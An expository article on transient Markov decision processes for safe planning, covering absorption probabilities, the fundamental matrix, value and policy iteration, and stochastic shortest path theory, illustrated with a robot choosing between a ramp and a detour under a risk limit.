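# Reachability and absorption analysis in transient Markov decision processes for safe planning

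## The model, and absorption under a fixed policy

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent whose actions have uncertain results. At each step the agent is in some state and chooses an action, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. An MDP is transient if every run ends because the agent, whatever it does, eventually enters a state it cannot leave. If some of these final states represent success and others failure, one can use reachability analysis, or absorption analysis, to calculate the probability of each ending and the expected length of a run, and then look for choices that make failure unlikely enough. Applications include mobile robots and autonomous vessels, which must reach a destination without passing through a state that represents damage or injury.

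### States, actions and policies

Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems*, build the finite version of the model from four parts:

- a finite set of states;
- for each state s, a finite and non-empty set of actions;
- for each state s and action a, the probability p(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′;
- a probability distribution α for the state in which the run begins.

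The next state depends only on the present state and action. *Quantitative Model-Checking of Controlled Discrete-Time Markov Processes* (Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues, 2014) gives a more general definition that allows a continuum of states, such as the energy levels in a power network. The ideas are the same, but integrals replace sums and measurability requires some care. With finitely many states and actions, sums and matrices are enough.

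A policy, also called a strategy, scheduler or adversary, is a rule for choosing actions. The last two names come from computer science, where a policy resolves choices that the model leaves open. Policies differ in the information they use. A history-dependent policy can depend on the whole sequence of past states and actions. A time-dependent policy, which most authors call a Markov policy, depends only on the present state and the number of steps so far. A stationary policy depends only on the present state, so it uses the same action probabilities every time a state is visited. Any of these policies can be randomised, assigning probabilities to several actions, or deterministic, selecting one action each time.

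Once the policy and the starting distribution are fixed, so is the probability of every path. The path that starts in s₀, takes action a₀, moves to s₁, takes a₁ and moves to s₂ has probability

α(s₀) · π₀(a₀ | s₀) · p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π₁(a₁ | s₀, a₀, s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₁),

where πₜ(a | history) is the probability that the policy π chooses action a at time t. Longer paths add further factors of the same two types. The agent controls the π factors and the world supplies the p factors.

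For any history-dependent policy, there is a time-dependent policy that gives every state-action pair the same probability at each time. At time t in state s, the new policy chooses action a with the conditional probability that the original policy chooses a at time t, given that the run is in s at that time. Both policies start from the same state distribution. If they give every state the same probability at time t, they also give every state-action pair the same probability at time t, and hence every state the same probability at time t + 1. By induction, they agree at all times, although their distributions over paths may differ. Omidi and colleagues use this classical result to show that the two policies also have the same probabilities of success and failure, provided that the agent never leaves a success or failure state after entering it. Under that condition, the probability of having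 entered such a state by time t equals the probability of being there at time t. Whether a stationary policy is also sufficient is a harder question, and the answer depends on whether the MDP is transient.

### The goal set, the unsafe set and the risk limit

A state is absorbing if every action available in it leads back to it with probability one. A set of states is absorbing if no action leads out of the set. Safe planning problems have two disjoint absorbing sets: a goal set, representing success, and an unsafe set, representing failure. Omidi and colleagues call these the reach and avoid sets, while Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, divide the terminal states into target and non-target states.

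A policy's goal probability is the probability that a run ever enters the goal set, and its risk is the probability that a run ever enters the unsafe set. A risk limit is the largest risk a policy may have. Omidi and colleagues write this limit as 1 − δ, where δ is the desired level of safety, so a risk limit of 0.1 corresponds to δ = 0.9. Their planning problem is to maximise the goal probability over all history-dependent policies whose risk is at most 1 − δ.

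Assuming that runs stop at the first goal or unsafe state loses little generality. To find the probability that an agent ever enters a given state, one can replace all transitions out of that state with a single transition back to it, because nothing after the first entry affects the answer. The replacement fails only if the agent may continue after entering an unsafe state and reaching the goal afterwards should still count. For that case, Omidi and colleagues describe a remedy from earlier work by Ávila and Junca, which adds to each state a binary variable that records whether the agent has already visited an unsafe state. This at most doubles the number of states.

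A designer who has set a risk limit needs to know whether any policy meets it. If one does, the designer then needs to know the highest probability of reaching the goal among policies that meet the limit, and how many steps the agent needs to achieve that probability. The rest of the theory is largely methods for answering these three questions and the conditions under which those methods work.

### A robot with two routes

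Suppose a robot has to get from the state Start to a goal. It can cross a ramp or try a detour. The action "cross" takes it from Start to the state Ramp with probability 1. The action "detour" takes it to the goal with probability 0.19, to an unsafe state with probability 0.01, and leaves it at Start with probability 0.8. The only action at Ramp leads to the goal with probability 0.7, back to Start with probability 0.2, and to the unsafe state with probability 0.1. Every action takes one step.

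| State | Action | to Start | to Ramp | to goal | to unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | cross | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Start | detour | 0.8 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Ramp | (only one) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The robot has a choice only at Start, so there are two deterministic stationary policies, "always cross" and "always detour". "Cross at the first step and detour ever after" is a time-dependent policy. Under a history-dependent policy, the robot might toss a coin to choose its action at each visit to Start until it first returns from the ramp, and from then on always take the detour. If it is at Start after two steps, it may have tried the detour twice or slipped back from the ramp, and its next action depends on which happened.

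A stationary policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, a random process with states and transition probabilities but no choices. The probability of moving from s to s′ in the chain is the average of the MDP's probabilities over the actions that the policy might choose:

P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · p(s′ | s, a).

For a deterministic policy, the sum has a single term, so the chain's transition probabilities come directly from the table. The policy "always cross" uses the first and third rows, and "always detour" uses the second and third. Under a time-dependent policy, the transition matrix P can change from step to step. Under a history-dependent policy, the sequence of states may not be a Markov chain, because the action, and therefore the next state, can depend on states before the current one.

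To study where a chain ends, it helps to list the non-absorbing states first and the goal and unsafe states last. The rows of P for the non-absorbing states then split into two blocks. The square block Q holds the probabilities of moving from one non-absorbing state to another. The block R holds the probabilities of moving straight to the goal or to the unsafe state. If the goal set has many states, one can merge them into a single state without changing Q, and the same goes for the unsafe set. With the order Start, Ramp for the rows, and goal, unsafe for the columns of R, the blocks for "always cross" are

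- Q with rows (0, 1) and (0.2, 0);
- R with rows (0, 0) and (0.7, 0.1).

For "always detour" they are

- Q with rows (0.8, 0) and (0.2, 0);
- R with rows (0.19, 0.01) and (0.7, 0.1).

### From gambler's ruin to the fundamental matrix

The oldest problem of this type is the gambler's ruin. According to *A Note on the History of the Gambler's Ruin Problem* (2013), Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat were the first to solve it, and Christiaan Huygens published it in 1657. Two players, A and B, start with 12 tokens each and throw three dice. When the dice total 14, which can happen in 15 ways, A takes a token from B. When they total 11, which can happen in 27 ways, B takes a token from A. Other throws do not count, and the game ends when one player has all 24 tokens. In modern terms, the number of tokens A holds is the state of a Markov chain with absorbing states 0 and 24.

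Pulskamp (2009), in *Solution to Huygen's Fifth Exercise*, solves the problem by looking one step ahead. Let u(n) be the probability that A wins when A holds n tokens. Of the throws that count, A wins 15 in 42, or 5/14, so

u(n) = (5/14) · u(n + 1) + (9/14) · u(n − 1), with u(0) = 0 and u(24) = 1.

Every solution of the equation has the form a + b(9/5)ⁿ, and the two end conditions fix a and b. For equal stakes, u(12) = 5¹² / (5¹² + 9¹²), or about 0.00086. The odds against A are 9 to 5 on a single token and about 1,157 to 1 over the whole game.

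Huygens's players decide nothing, but a gambler who chooses the stakes faces an MDP. Grinstead and Snell (1997), in the chapter *Markov Chains*, set an exercise about a prisoner, Smith, who has 3 dollars, needs 8 for bail, and wins each bet against a guard with probability 0.4. Smith can bet one dollar at a time, or can each time bet as much as possible without going beyond what is still needed. Each of these rules is a stationary policy and produces its own absorbing chain. For the timid policy the general formula for gambler's ruin applies. With probability p of winning each one-dollar bet, q = 1 − p of losing it, x dollars at the start and a target of T, the probability of success is

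((q/p)ˣ − 1) / ((q/p)ᵀ − 1), or x/T if p = q.

This gives Smith a 0.096 probability of success, after about 11 bets on average. Under the bold policy, Smith makes at most three bets. Smith first stakes all 3 dollars. If that bet wins, Smith has 6 dollars and stakes 2. If the second bet loses, Smith stakes the remaining 4. The probability of success is 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.256, and the game lasts 1.64 bets on average. The choice of policy can therefore more than double the probability of success, even though every bet has the same odds.

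Andrei Markov introduced the general theory of such chains in 1907. The standard modern treatment of absorbing chains is Kemeny and Snell's textbook *Finite Markov Chains* (1976, first published in 1960). Earlier authors had usually given the quantities of interest as infinite series or in terms of eigenvalues. Kemeny and Snell derived nearly all of them from one matrix, which they named the fundamental matrix, by elementary matrix operations. They thought their formulas were simpler than the ones with eigenvalues because the entries of the fundamental matrix, unlike eigenvalues, have a direct probabilistic meaning. They also wrote programs for the IBM 704 computer to compute these quantities from the transition matrix.

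That meaning comes from the powers of Q. The entry of Q in row i and column j is the probability of going from the non-absorbing state i to the non-absorbing state j in one step. The same entry of Q² is the probability of being in j after two steps, since matrix multiplication adds up the possible states in between, and in general the entry of Qⁿ is the probability of being in j after n steps. Now count visits. Let X(n) be 1 if the chain is in j after n steps and 0 if it is not. The total number of visits to j is X(0) + X(1) + X(2) + …, and the expected value of X(n) is the (i, j) entry of Qⁿ. The expected numbers of visits are therefore the entries of

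N = I + Q + Q² + Q³ + …,

where I is the identity matrix and counts the starting position as a visit. This N is the fundamental matrix.

The series is a geometric series of matrices, and one sums it much as one sums a series of numbers. Multiplying out shows that

(I − Q)(I + Q + … + Qⁿ) = I − Qⁿ⁺¹,

because all the other terms cancel. Suppose that Qⁿ tends to zero as n grows. Then I − Q has an inverse: if a vector x satisfies (I − Q)x = 0, then x = Qx = Q²x = … = Qⁿx, and since the last expression tends to zero, x must be zero. Multiply both sides of the equation by this inverse and let n grow, and the result is

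N = (I − Q)⁻¹.

Absorption probabilities follow from the visits. To end in a given absorbing state, the chain must at some step be in a non-absorbing state k and then jump from k to the absorbing state. The expected number of such jumps is the expected number of visits to k times the probability of the jump, added up over all k. A run makes at most one jump of this kind, so the expected number of jumps is equal to the probability that one happens. In matrix form, the absorption probabilities are the entries of

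B = NR.

A chain that has not yet ended spends each step in exactly one non-absorbing state, so the expected number of steps before absorption is the sum of the expected visits. If **1** is a column of ones, the expected times are

t = N**1**.

Kemeny and Snell also derive B by the method used for gambler's ruin. From state i the chain either moves directly to the absorbing state or moves to a non-absorbing state and continues from there, so B = R + QB. Solving for B gives (I − Q)⁻¹R again. For large chains, one usually solves this linear system directly, without computing the inverse.

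### The two robot policies compared

For the robot that always crosses, Q² is 0.2 times the identity matrix, because the robot can be at Start again after two steps only by slipping back from the ramp. The series becomes (I + Q)(1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …) = 1.25(I + Q), so N has rows (1.25, 1.25) and (0.25, 1.25). A robot that begins at Start is there an average of 1.25 times and on the ramp an average of 1.25 times. Each time it is on the ramp, it reaches the goal with probability 0.7 and fails with probability 0.1, so its goal probability is 1.25 × 0.7 = 0.875 and its risk is 1.25 × 0.1 = 0.125. The expected time is 1.25 + 1.25 = 2.5 steps.

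For the robot that always takes the detour, I − Q has rows (0.2, 0) and (−0.2, 1), and its inverse N has rows (5, 0) and (1, 1). The robot is at Start five times on average and never on the ramp. Its goal probability is 5 × 0.19 = 0.95, its risk is 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, and its expected time is 5 steps.

| Policy, from Start | Visits to Start | Visits to Ramp | Goal probability | Risk | Expected steps |
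|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cross | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 2.5 |
| Always detour | 5 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 5 |

The chance of eventually reaching the goal depends on the ratio of success to failure among the steps that end in one or the other. This ratio is 19 to 1 for the detour and 7 to 1 for the ramp, so the detour is more likely to succeed, even though a single step of it reaches the goal with probability only 0.19. A step that ends in neither success nor failure can be repeated, and the only loss is time.

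The second row of each matrix describes a robot that starts on the ramp. If it always takes the detour after slipping back, its goal probability is 1 × 0.19 + 1 × 0.7 = 0.89 and its expected time is 2 steps. The time-dependent policy "cross at the first step and detour ever after" always reaches the ramp in its first step, so it has a goal probability of 0.89, a risk of 0.11 and an expected time of 3 steps.

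In all these cases the goal probability and the risk add up to one. Each row of P adds up to one, so R**1** = **1** − Q**1** = (I − Q)**1**, and multiplying by N gives NR**1** = **1**. When a run is certain to end, and can end only in the goal set or the unsafe set, a policy that lowers the risk raises the goal probability by the same amount. Answering the designer's question about risk therefore also answers the one about goal probability, and the only remaining tradeoff is between safety and time. With a risk limit of 0.1, "always detour" meets the limit and "always cross" does not, and any policy that meets the limit has a goal probability of at least 0.9. The detour takes twice as long on average, so a designer who wants shorter runs might want the policy to cross as often as the limit allows, which requires a mixture of the two policies.

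Kemeny and Snell also give the variance of the number of steps to absorption. From state i, it is the i-th entry of (2N − I)t minus the square of the i-th entry of t. For the robot, the variance is 1.25 for crossing and 20 for the detour, so the standard deviations are about 1.1 and 4.5 steps. After ten steps, the probability that the robot is still under way is 0.2⁵, about 0.0003, if it crosses and 0.8¹⁰, about 0.11, if it takes the detour. Kemeny and Snell found large variances in their random-walk example and warned that the mean is then a fairly unreliable estimate. The warning also applies to the detour, and it matters if the robot has a deadline or a limited battery.

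### Transient states and transient decision processes

The formulas require Qⁿ to tend to zero, which happens only if every state in Q is transient. A state is transient if the chain can move from it to a state from which it can never return. All other states are ergodic. They form groups within which the chain can go from any state to any other, and the chain never leaves a group once it has entered. An absorbing state is an ergodic group with a single member.

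Suppose that every state covered by Q is transient, so the only ergodic states are the goal and unsafe states. A finite chain can reach an ergodic state from any starting state, so each state covered by Q has a path to an absorbing state. Let m be a number such that each of these states has such a path of at most m steps, and let c be the smallest probability, over the same states, of absorption within m steps. Because there are finitely many states, c is greater than zero. The probability that the chain has not been absorbed is at most 1 − c after m steps, and at most (1 − c)ᵏ after km steps. The entries of Qⁿ therefore shrink at least as fast as a geometric sequence, so the series for N converges.

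Conversely, suppose some state covered by Q is not transient. It belongs to an ergodic group, which contains no goal or unsafe state because the chain could not return from one. A chain that starts in the group never leaves it, so the row of Qⁿ for any state in the group sums to one for every n. The same row of I + Q + … + Qⁿ sums to n + 1, which grows without bound, so the expected number of visits to at least one state is infinite. I − Q also has no inverse, because within the group each of its rows sums to zero. So the series converges exactly when all the states covered by Q are transient.

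All of this concerns one chain, and therefore one policy. In an MDP, a state can be transient under one policy and not under another. In an example from Omidi and colleagues, a single state lies outside the goal and unsafe sets, and the agent has two actions there. "Stay" keeps the agent where it is. "Try" also leaves it there with probability 0.9, but leads to the unsafe state with probability 0.1β and to the goal with probability 0.1(1 − β), where β is some number between 0 and 1. Consider a stationary policy that tries with probability w at each step. If w is greater than zero, the single entry of Q is 1 − 0.1w, so N = 10/w and the risk is (10/w) × 0.1βw = β, which does not depend on w. An agent that tries at every step needs 10 steps on average and one that tries with probability 0.01 needs 1,000, but both run the same risk. At w = 0 the state is no longer transient. The single entry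 of Q is 1, the series is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, and the agent stays forever, so its risk and goal probability are both zero. The risk therefore jumps from β to zero, and goal probability and risk no longer add up to one.

An MDP is transient only if every policy reaches an absorbing state with probability one. The robot's MDP is transient. A robot on the ramp finishes in its next step with probability 0.8. A robot at Start that tries the detour finishes at once with probability 0.2, and one that crosses finishes at the step after with probability 0.8. So under any policy, even one that uses memory, a robot that has not finished does so within the next two steps with probability at least 0.2, and the probability that it is still under way after 2k steps is at most 0.8ᵏ. If the robot had an extra action, "wait", that left it at Start with certainty, the MDP would no longer be transient, although both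 of the original policies would give the same results.

Chang and Bansal express the same assumption by requiring that no end component contain a non-terminal state. An end component is a set of states, with some of their actions, in which an agent can remain forever and keep visiting every state. In the example of Omidi and colleagues, the non-absorbing state together with the action "stay" is an end component. Ruling out such components by testing policies one at a time is impractical for all but very small models, because 50 states with two actions each already allow 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, deterministic stationary policies. A practical test has to work on the MDP as a whole, and mathematicians developed such conditions between 1962 and 1991.

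## Transient decision processes, 1962 to 1991

The earliest of these conditions came from a pursuit problem. In 1962 J. H. Eaton and L. A. Zadeh considered a pursuer who tries to intercept, in the least expected time, a target that moves at random among finitely many positions. If the state consists of both the pursuer's and the target's positions, capture becomes an absorbing state and the moving target becomes a fixed destination. In *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (1991), Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis report that Derman later called this the "first passage problem" and Whittle called it "transient programming". They added another name, the stochastic shortest path problem.

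### Total cost without discounting

In all these versions, each action a in a state s has a cost c(s, a), and the aim is to minimise the expected sum of the costs until the run ends. In a discounted problem, a cost that arises t steps from now is multiplied by βᵗ, for some β below 1, which keeps the sum finite even if the run never ends. Without discounting, the sum is sure to be finite only if runs end soon enough.

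Expected time, risk and goal probability are total costs of this kind. If every step has cost 1, the total is the number of steps. If c(s, a) is the probability that a leads from s directly to the unsafe set, the expected total is the risk, for the same reason as in the formula B = NR. Replacing the unsafe set with the goal set gives the goal probability, which is maximized instead of minimized.

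Let v(s) be the least expected total cost from s, with v equal to zero in the absorbing states. Looking one step ahead, as in the gambler's ruin, gives the optimality equation

v(s) = minₐ [c(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) · v(s′)].

For the robot's risk, v(Start) is the smaller of v(Ramp) and 0.01 + 0.8 · v(Start), and v(Ramp) is 0.1 + 0.2 · v(Start).

Sladký (1968), in *O Eatonově-Zadehově metodě* ("On the Eaton–Zadeh method"), sets out Eaton and Zadeh's way of solving the equation when every policy reaches the target. One picks any starting values for v, puts them into the right-hand side, takes the results as the new values, and repeats until the values hardly change. Most authors now call this value iteration. If the robot's calculation starts from zero, the values after k rounds are the smallest possible probabilities of failing within k steps:

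| Round | v(Start) | v(Ramp) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 0.102 |
| 4 | 0.0244 | 0.1036 |
| Limit | 0.05 | 0.11 |

With one step left, crossing is safer because the robot cannot fail on its way to the ramp. With two or more steps left, the detour is safer, and the value for Start after k rounds is 0.05 · (1 − 0.8ᵏ⁻¹).

Sladký compares this with policy iteration, which alternates between computing the current policy's costs exactly and switching to any action that looks better given those costs. If the robot begins with "always cross", its risk is 0.125 from either state. Trying the detour once and then crossing would have a risk of 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.11, so the robot switches to the detour. The new policy has risks of 0.05 and 0.11. Crossing once would now raise the risk at Start to 0.11, so the procedure stops. Policy iteration finds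 an optimal policy after finitely many rounds, whereas value iteration may only approach the optimal values. Sladký ran both on an LGP-21 computer for a handful of small examples and reports that policy iteration usually did much better and depended far less on the problem.

The least possible risk from Start is therefore 0.05. No policy meets a risk limit of 0.04, provided that the optimality equation has only one solution and that no history-dependent policy does better than the best stationary policy. Both conditions hold in every finite transient MDP. Sladký notes that Eaton and Zadeh had not proved the one about stationary policies and that Derman later did.

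### Three equivalent conditions

In a finite MDP, the following conditions are equivalent:

- every deterministic stationary policy reaches an absorbing state with probability one, whatever the starting state;
- the largest expected time to absorption, over all policies and starting states, is finite;
- some non-negative function m, equal to zero in the absorbing states, satisfies m(s) ≥ 1 + Σ p(s′ | s, a) · m(s′) for every non-absorbing state s and every action a.

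Suppose such an m exists. Whatever the agent does, each step before absorption lowers the expected value of m by at least 1. Since m cannot fall below zero, the expected number of steps from s is at most m(s). This bound also holds for history-dependent policies, because the inequality holds for every action. A finite expected time implies absorption with probability one, since otherwise the process would run forever with positive probability.

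It remains to construct m, knowing only that every deterministic stationary policy reaches an absorbing state. Take any such policy and compute its expected times t = N**1**. If some action a in some state s makes 1 + Σ p(s′ | s, a) · t(s′) greater than t(s), switch to a in s. Let Q be the matrix for the new policy. Then t ≤ **1** + Qt, and inserting this inequality into itself n times gives

t ≤ (I + Q + … + Qⁿ)**1** + Qⁿ⁺¹t.

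As n grows, the last term tends to zero and the term before it tends to the expected times of the new policy. The new policy therefore takes at least as long from every state, and longer from s. Since the times keep rising, no policy can come up twice. There are only finitely many policies, so the switching must stop. At that point t satisfies the inequality for every action and can serve as m.

This is policy iteration with the goal of maximizing the expected time to absorption, and the resulting m is that maximum. For the robot, "always cross" takes 2.5 steps on average from Start and 1.5 from Ramp. Taking the detour once from Start and then always crossing takes 1 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 3 steps, so the detour replaces crossing there. The times become m(Start) = 5 and m(Ramp) = 2. Crossing once from Start would now take only 1 + 2 = 3 steps, so the detour stays. Feinberg and Huang (2015), in *On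 the Reduction of Total-Cost and Average-Cost MDPs to Discounted MDPs*, prove a version of the equivalence between bounded times and the existence of m that also holds for infinitely many states.

A simple marking procedure can test whether an MDP is transient without computing m. It first marks the absorbing states, then repeatedly marks every state in which each action has a positive probability of leading to a marked state, until no more states qualify. The MDP is transient exactly when every state is marked. Any unmarked state has an action that leads only to unmarked states, and an agent who keeps choosing such actions never finishes. If every state is marked, the agent always has a positive probability of moving to a state marked earlier, and so of finishing within as many steps as there are states.

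In the robot example, Ramp gets its mark in the first round and Start in the second. If the robot also had the action "wait", Start would never get one. An MDP with 50 states and two actions in each needs at most 50 rounds of 100 checks, or 5,000 checks, instead of a check of all 2⁵⁰ policies. Feinberg and Huang also point to a procedure by Eric Denardo for a wider class of models, in which the transition weights out of a state can add up to more than one, as in a population whose members have several offspring. That procedure is strongly polynomial, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations is at most a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, however many digits the data have.

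### A norm in which errors shrink

Let T be the operation that turns a set of values v into the right-hand side of the optimality equation. Value iteration applies T repeatedly. T is a contraction if it brings any two sets of values closer together by a fixed factor. In that case, the equation has only one solution, and value iteration approaches it from any starting point. But T need not be a contraction under the ordinary measure of distance, which is the largest difference in any state. For example, when crossing is the better action, an error of 0.01 in v(Ramp) becomes an error of 0.01 in v(Start).

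The remedy is to divide the difference in each state by m. The distance between u and v is then

‖u − v‖ = maxₛ |u(s) − v(s)| / m(s).

In this norm, the error of 0.01 counts as 0.005 at Ramp and as only 0.002 once it reaches Start. The general argument is short. If the distance between u and v is d, then they differ by at most d · m(s′) in each state s′. For any action a in s, the two right-hand sides therefore differ by at most d · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · m(s′), and by the inequality for m this is at most d · (m(s) − 1). Taking the minimum over actions cannot increase the largest difference. Dividing by m(s) gives

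‖Tu − Tv‖ ≤ (1 − 1/K) · ‖u − v‖,

where K is the largest value of m. For the robot K is 5, and the factor is 0.8.

The optimality equation has only one solution. If two solutions were a distance d apart, d would be at most 0.8d, so d must be zero. Value iteration converges because each round reduces the distance to the solution by at least a fifth. In the robot example, the error at Start falls by exactly a fifth in each round from the second on, so no faster rate can be proved for this example.

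Choosing, in each state, an action that attains the minimum gives an optimal stationary policy. The solution v satisfies this policy's cost equation, v = c + Qv, whose only solution is the policy's expected cost. Any other policy, even one with memory, has an expected cost over its first n steps of at least v(s) minus the expected value of v after those steps. That expected value tends to zero as n grows because every run ends, so no policy has an expected cost below v(s).

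Arthur Veinott published the contraction result for finite models in 1969 and credited it to Alan Hoffman. In 1978, Stanley Pliska extended the theory to general state and action spaces, assuming a single bound, θ, on the expected time under every policy and from every state. James and Collins (2006), in *An Analysis of Transient Markov Decision Processes*, proved that T is a contraction under Pliska's assumptions, with the factor 1 − 1/θ. They also proved a result that needs no weights. If more than a fraction δ of the runs were unfinished after k steps, the same would be true at each earlier step, so the expected time would exceed kδ. Once k is greater than θ/δ, k rounds of value iteration therefore shrink the ordinary distance to at most δ times its starting value. For the robot, this guarantees that at most half of the runs are unfinished after 11 steps under any policy. The true maximum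 fraction is about 0.11, which occurs when the robot tries the detour ten times and then crosses.

### From a transient MDP to a discounted one

It has long been standard to rewrite a discounted MDP as a transient one. In place of discounting, one lets every run stop with probability 1 − β at each step, which has the same effect on the expected sum. Feinberg and Huang study the opposite direction, which starts from Hoffman's and Veinott's idea. Given m and K, choose a discount factor β between 1 − 1/K and 1 and define

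- new costs c(s, a) / m(s);
- new probabilities p(s′ | s, a) · m(s′) / (β · m(s)) between non-absorbing states;
- an extra absorbing state without cost, which receives whatever probability is left over.

The inequality for m ensures that the new probabilities out of a state add up to at most one. Along a path from s₀ to sₙ, the ratios m(s′)/m(s) multiply to m(sₙ)/m(s₀), and the factors 1/β cancel the discounting. Every policy's discounted cost in the new model is therefore its old total cost divided by m(s₀), so the two models have the same optimal actions. For the robot's risk, with β = 0.8, the new model is:

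| State | Action | to Start | to Ramp | to extra state | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | cross | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Start | detour | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Ramp | (only one) | 0.625 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.05 |

Under "always detour", the discounted cost from Start is 0.002 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.01, and multiplying by m(Start) = 5 gives back the risk of 0.05.

Results on discounted problems, including limits on computing time, therefore also apply to transient ones. If an MDP has n non-absorbing states and ℓ state-action pairs, policy iteration needs at most about (ℓ − n) · K · log K rounds, each of which involves solving one system of linear equations. Feinberg and Huang derive this limit from Bruno Scherrer's bound for discounted MDPs, and it agrees with one Denardo had obtained directly. With 50 states, two actions in each and a largest expected time K of 100 steps, the limit is about 23,000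 rounds.

The bound is useful only if K is moderate, and transience alone does not guarantee that. Suppose an agent must pass through 50 states in a row, and in each state it moves forward with probability 1/2 and otherwise returns to the beginning. The expected time to get through is the expected number of fair coin tosses until 50 heads in a row, which is 2⁵¹ − 2. This process is transient, but its contraction factor is so close to 1 that the guaranteed rate of convergence is too slow to be useful.

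### Shortest paths with improper policies

Many planning problems are not transient, because the agent is free to wait or to go in circles. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis asked how much of the theory survives. They call a stationary policy proper if it reaches the destination with probability one from every state, and improper otherwise. For finitely many states and actions they assume that

- at least one policy is proper;
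- every improper policy has infinite cost from at least one starting state.

Costs may be negative as well as positive, which earlier theory did not allow. Eaton and Zadeh had required every step to have a positive cost, which made the total cost of an endless run infinite. In an ordinary shortest-path problem on a road map, the assumptions mean that every point has a route to the destination and every loop has positive length.

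Under these assumptions the optimality equation still has exactly one solution, value iteration converges to it from any starting values, and policy iteration finds an optimal proper policy if it begins with a proper one. However, value iteration no longer has a guaranteed rate of convergence. In an example from Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, an agent in a single state can stay at a cost of 1 or leave for the destination at a cost of 2, so each round replaces v with the smaller of 1 + v and 2. A round adds 1 to any value below 1, so two such values stay the same distance apart in any norm. Starting from −100, value iteration needs 102 rounds to reach the solution, 2.

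The condition on improper policies is easy to violate. Give the robot the action "wait" again. If the cost is time, waiting forever costs infinitely much and the theory applies. If the cost is risk, waiting forever costs nothing. The equation for Start then becomes

v(Start) = min{v(Start), v(Ramp), 0.01 + 0.8 · v(Start)},

and every value of v(Start) up to 0.05 solves it. The least risk is now zero, since a robot that never moves never fails, but value iteration that begins with the old values, 0.05 and 0.11, stays there. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis give a similar example with a loop of length zero. When all costs are non-negative, they recover a unique non-negative solution by assuming that some proper policy is optimal. For the waiting robot that fails as well, because every proper policy has a risk of at least 0.05. Once an agent can avoid both success and failure forever, reachability probabilities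 need a different treatment, which relies on end components and dead ends.

Later authors relaxed the shortest-path assumptions further. Guillot and Stauffer (2017), in *The Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, require only that the agent can reach the target from every state and that there is no "transition cycle" of negative cost, a generalisation of a loop of negative length. They prove that the problem is still well-defined and solvable in weakly polynomial time, meaning that the number of operations may also grow with the number of digits in the data. James and Collins extended the results of Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis to general state spaces, but also assumed that the least cost has a lower bound. They could not determine whether this assumption is necessary when the states are uncountable.

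### Infinitely many states or actions

The equivalence of the three conditions depends on there being finitely many policies. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis describe a single non-absorbing state in which, at each step, the agent chooses any number u greater than 0 and at most 1, and finishes with probability u. Every stationary policy finishes with probability one, but the expected time, 1/u, has no upper limit. Under a time-dependent policy that chooses u = 1/4, then 1/16, then 1/64 and so on, the run continues forever with probability about 0.69.

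Several conditions that are equivalent in finite MDPs are no longer equivalent when there are infinitely many states. An MDP is absorbing for a given starting distribution if the expected time to absorption is finite under every policy. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (Feinberg and Piunovskiy, 2018) uses a stronger condition, uniform absorption, which requires the expected number of steps remaining before absorption after time n, calculated at the outset, to tend to zero at a common rate for all policies. Pliska's version of transience is stronger still, since it requires a single bound on the expected time to absorption for all starting states.

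An MDP can be absorbing without being uniformly absorbing. Consider states x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, with the start in x₀. In xₙ the agent can go on, which ends the run with probability 1/2 and otherwise leads to xₙ₊₁, or turn into a corridor and reach the end in exactly 2ⁿ steps. An agent who plans to turn off at xₙ gets that far with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the corridor adds exactly one step to the expected time for every n. The expected time is 3 − 2¹⁻ⁿ under this policy and 2 if the agent never turns off. It is below 3 under every policy, so the MDP is absorbing. It is not uniformly absorbing, because for any deadline, a policy that turns off far enough along has an expected one step or more after the deadline. No policy has the longest expected time, since policies come arbitrarily close to 3 but never reach it.

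A function m exists even here. It can be 2ⁿ + 2 in xₙ and the number of steps left in the corridors. But m is unbounded, and its expected value after t steps tends to 1 for an agent who always goes on. In *On the continuity of the projection mapping from strategic measures* (2024), Piunovskiy and Zhang require this expectation to tend to zero under every deterministic stationary policy, and they also impose a continuity condition. An m that meets these requirements is called a uniform Lyapunov function. If one exists, an MDP with countably many states is uniformly absorbing from each single initial state.

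Even then, the expected time until a run ends can be infinite if the starting state is random. In Piunovskiy and Zhang's example there are no choices, and a run in state x = 1, 2, 3, … ends with probability 2⁻ˣ at each step and otherwise stays in x, so the expected time from x is 2ˣ, which is finite. If the starting state is x with probability 0.4 × 0.6ˣ⁻¹, the expected time is infinite, because 2ˣ grows faster than these probabilities shrink.

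These distinctions affect whether an optimal policy exists. A policy's occupation measure gives the expected number of times the agent uses each state-action pair before absorption, and its total is the expected time to absorption. A set of such measures is compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set. A continuous cost always attains its minimum on a compact set. In the corridor example the set of occupation measures is not compact, because the totals approach 3 as the turning point moves outwards, but no policy has an occupation measure with that total.

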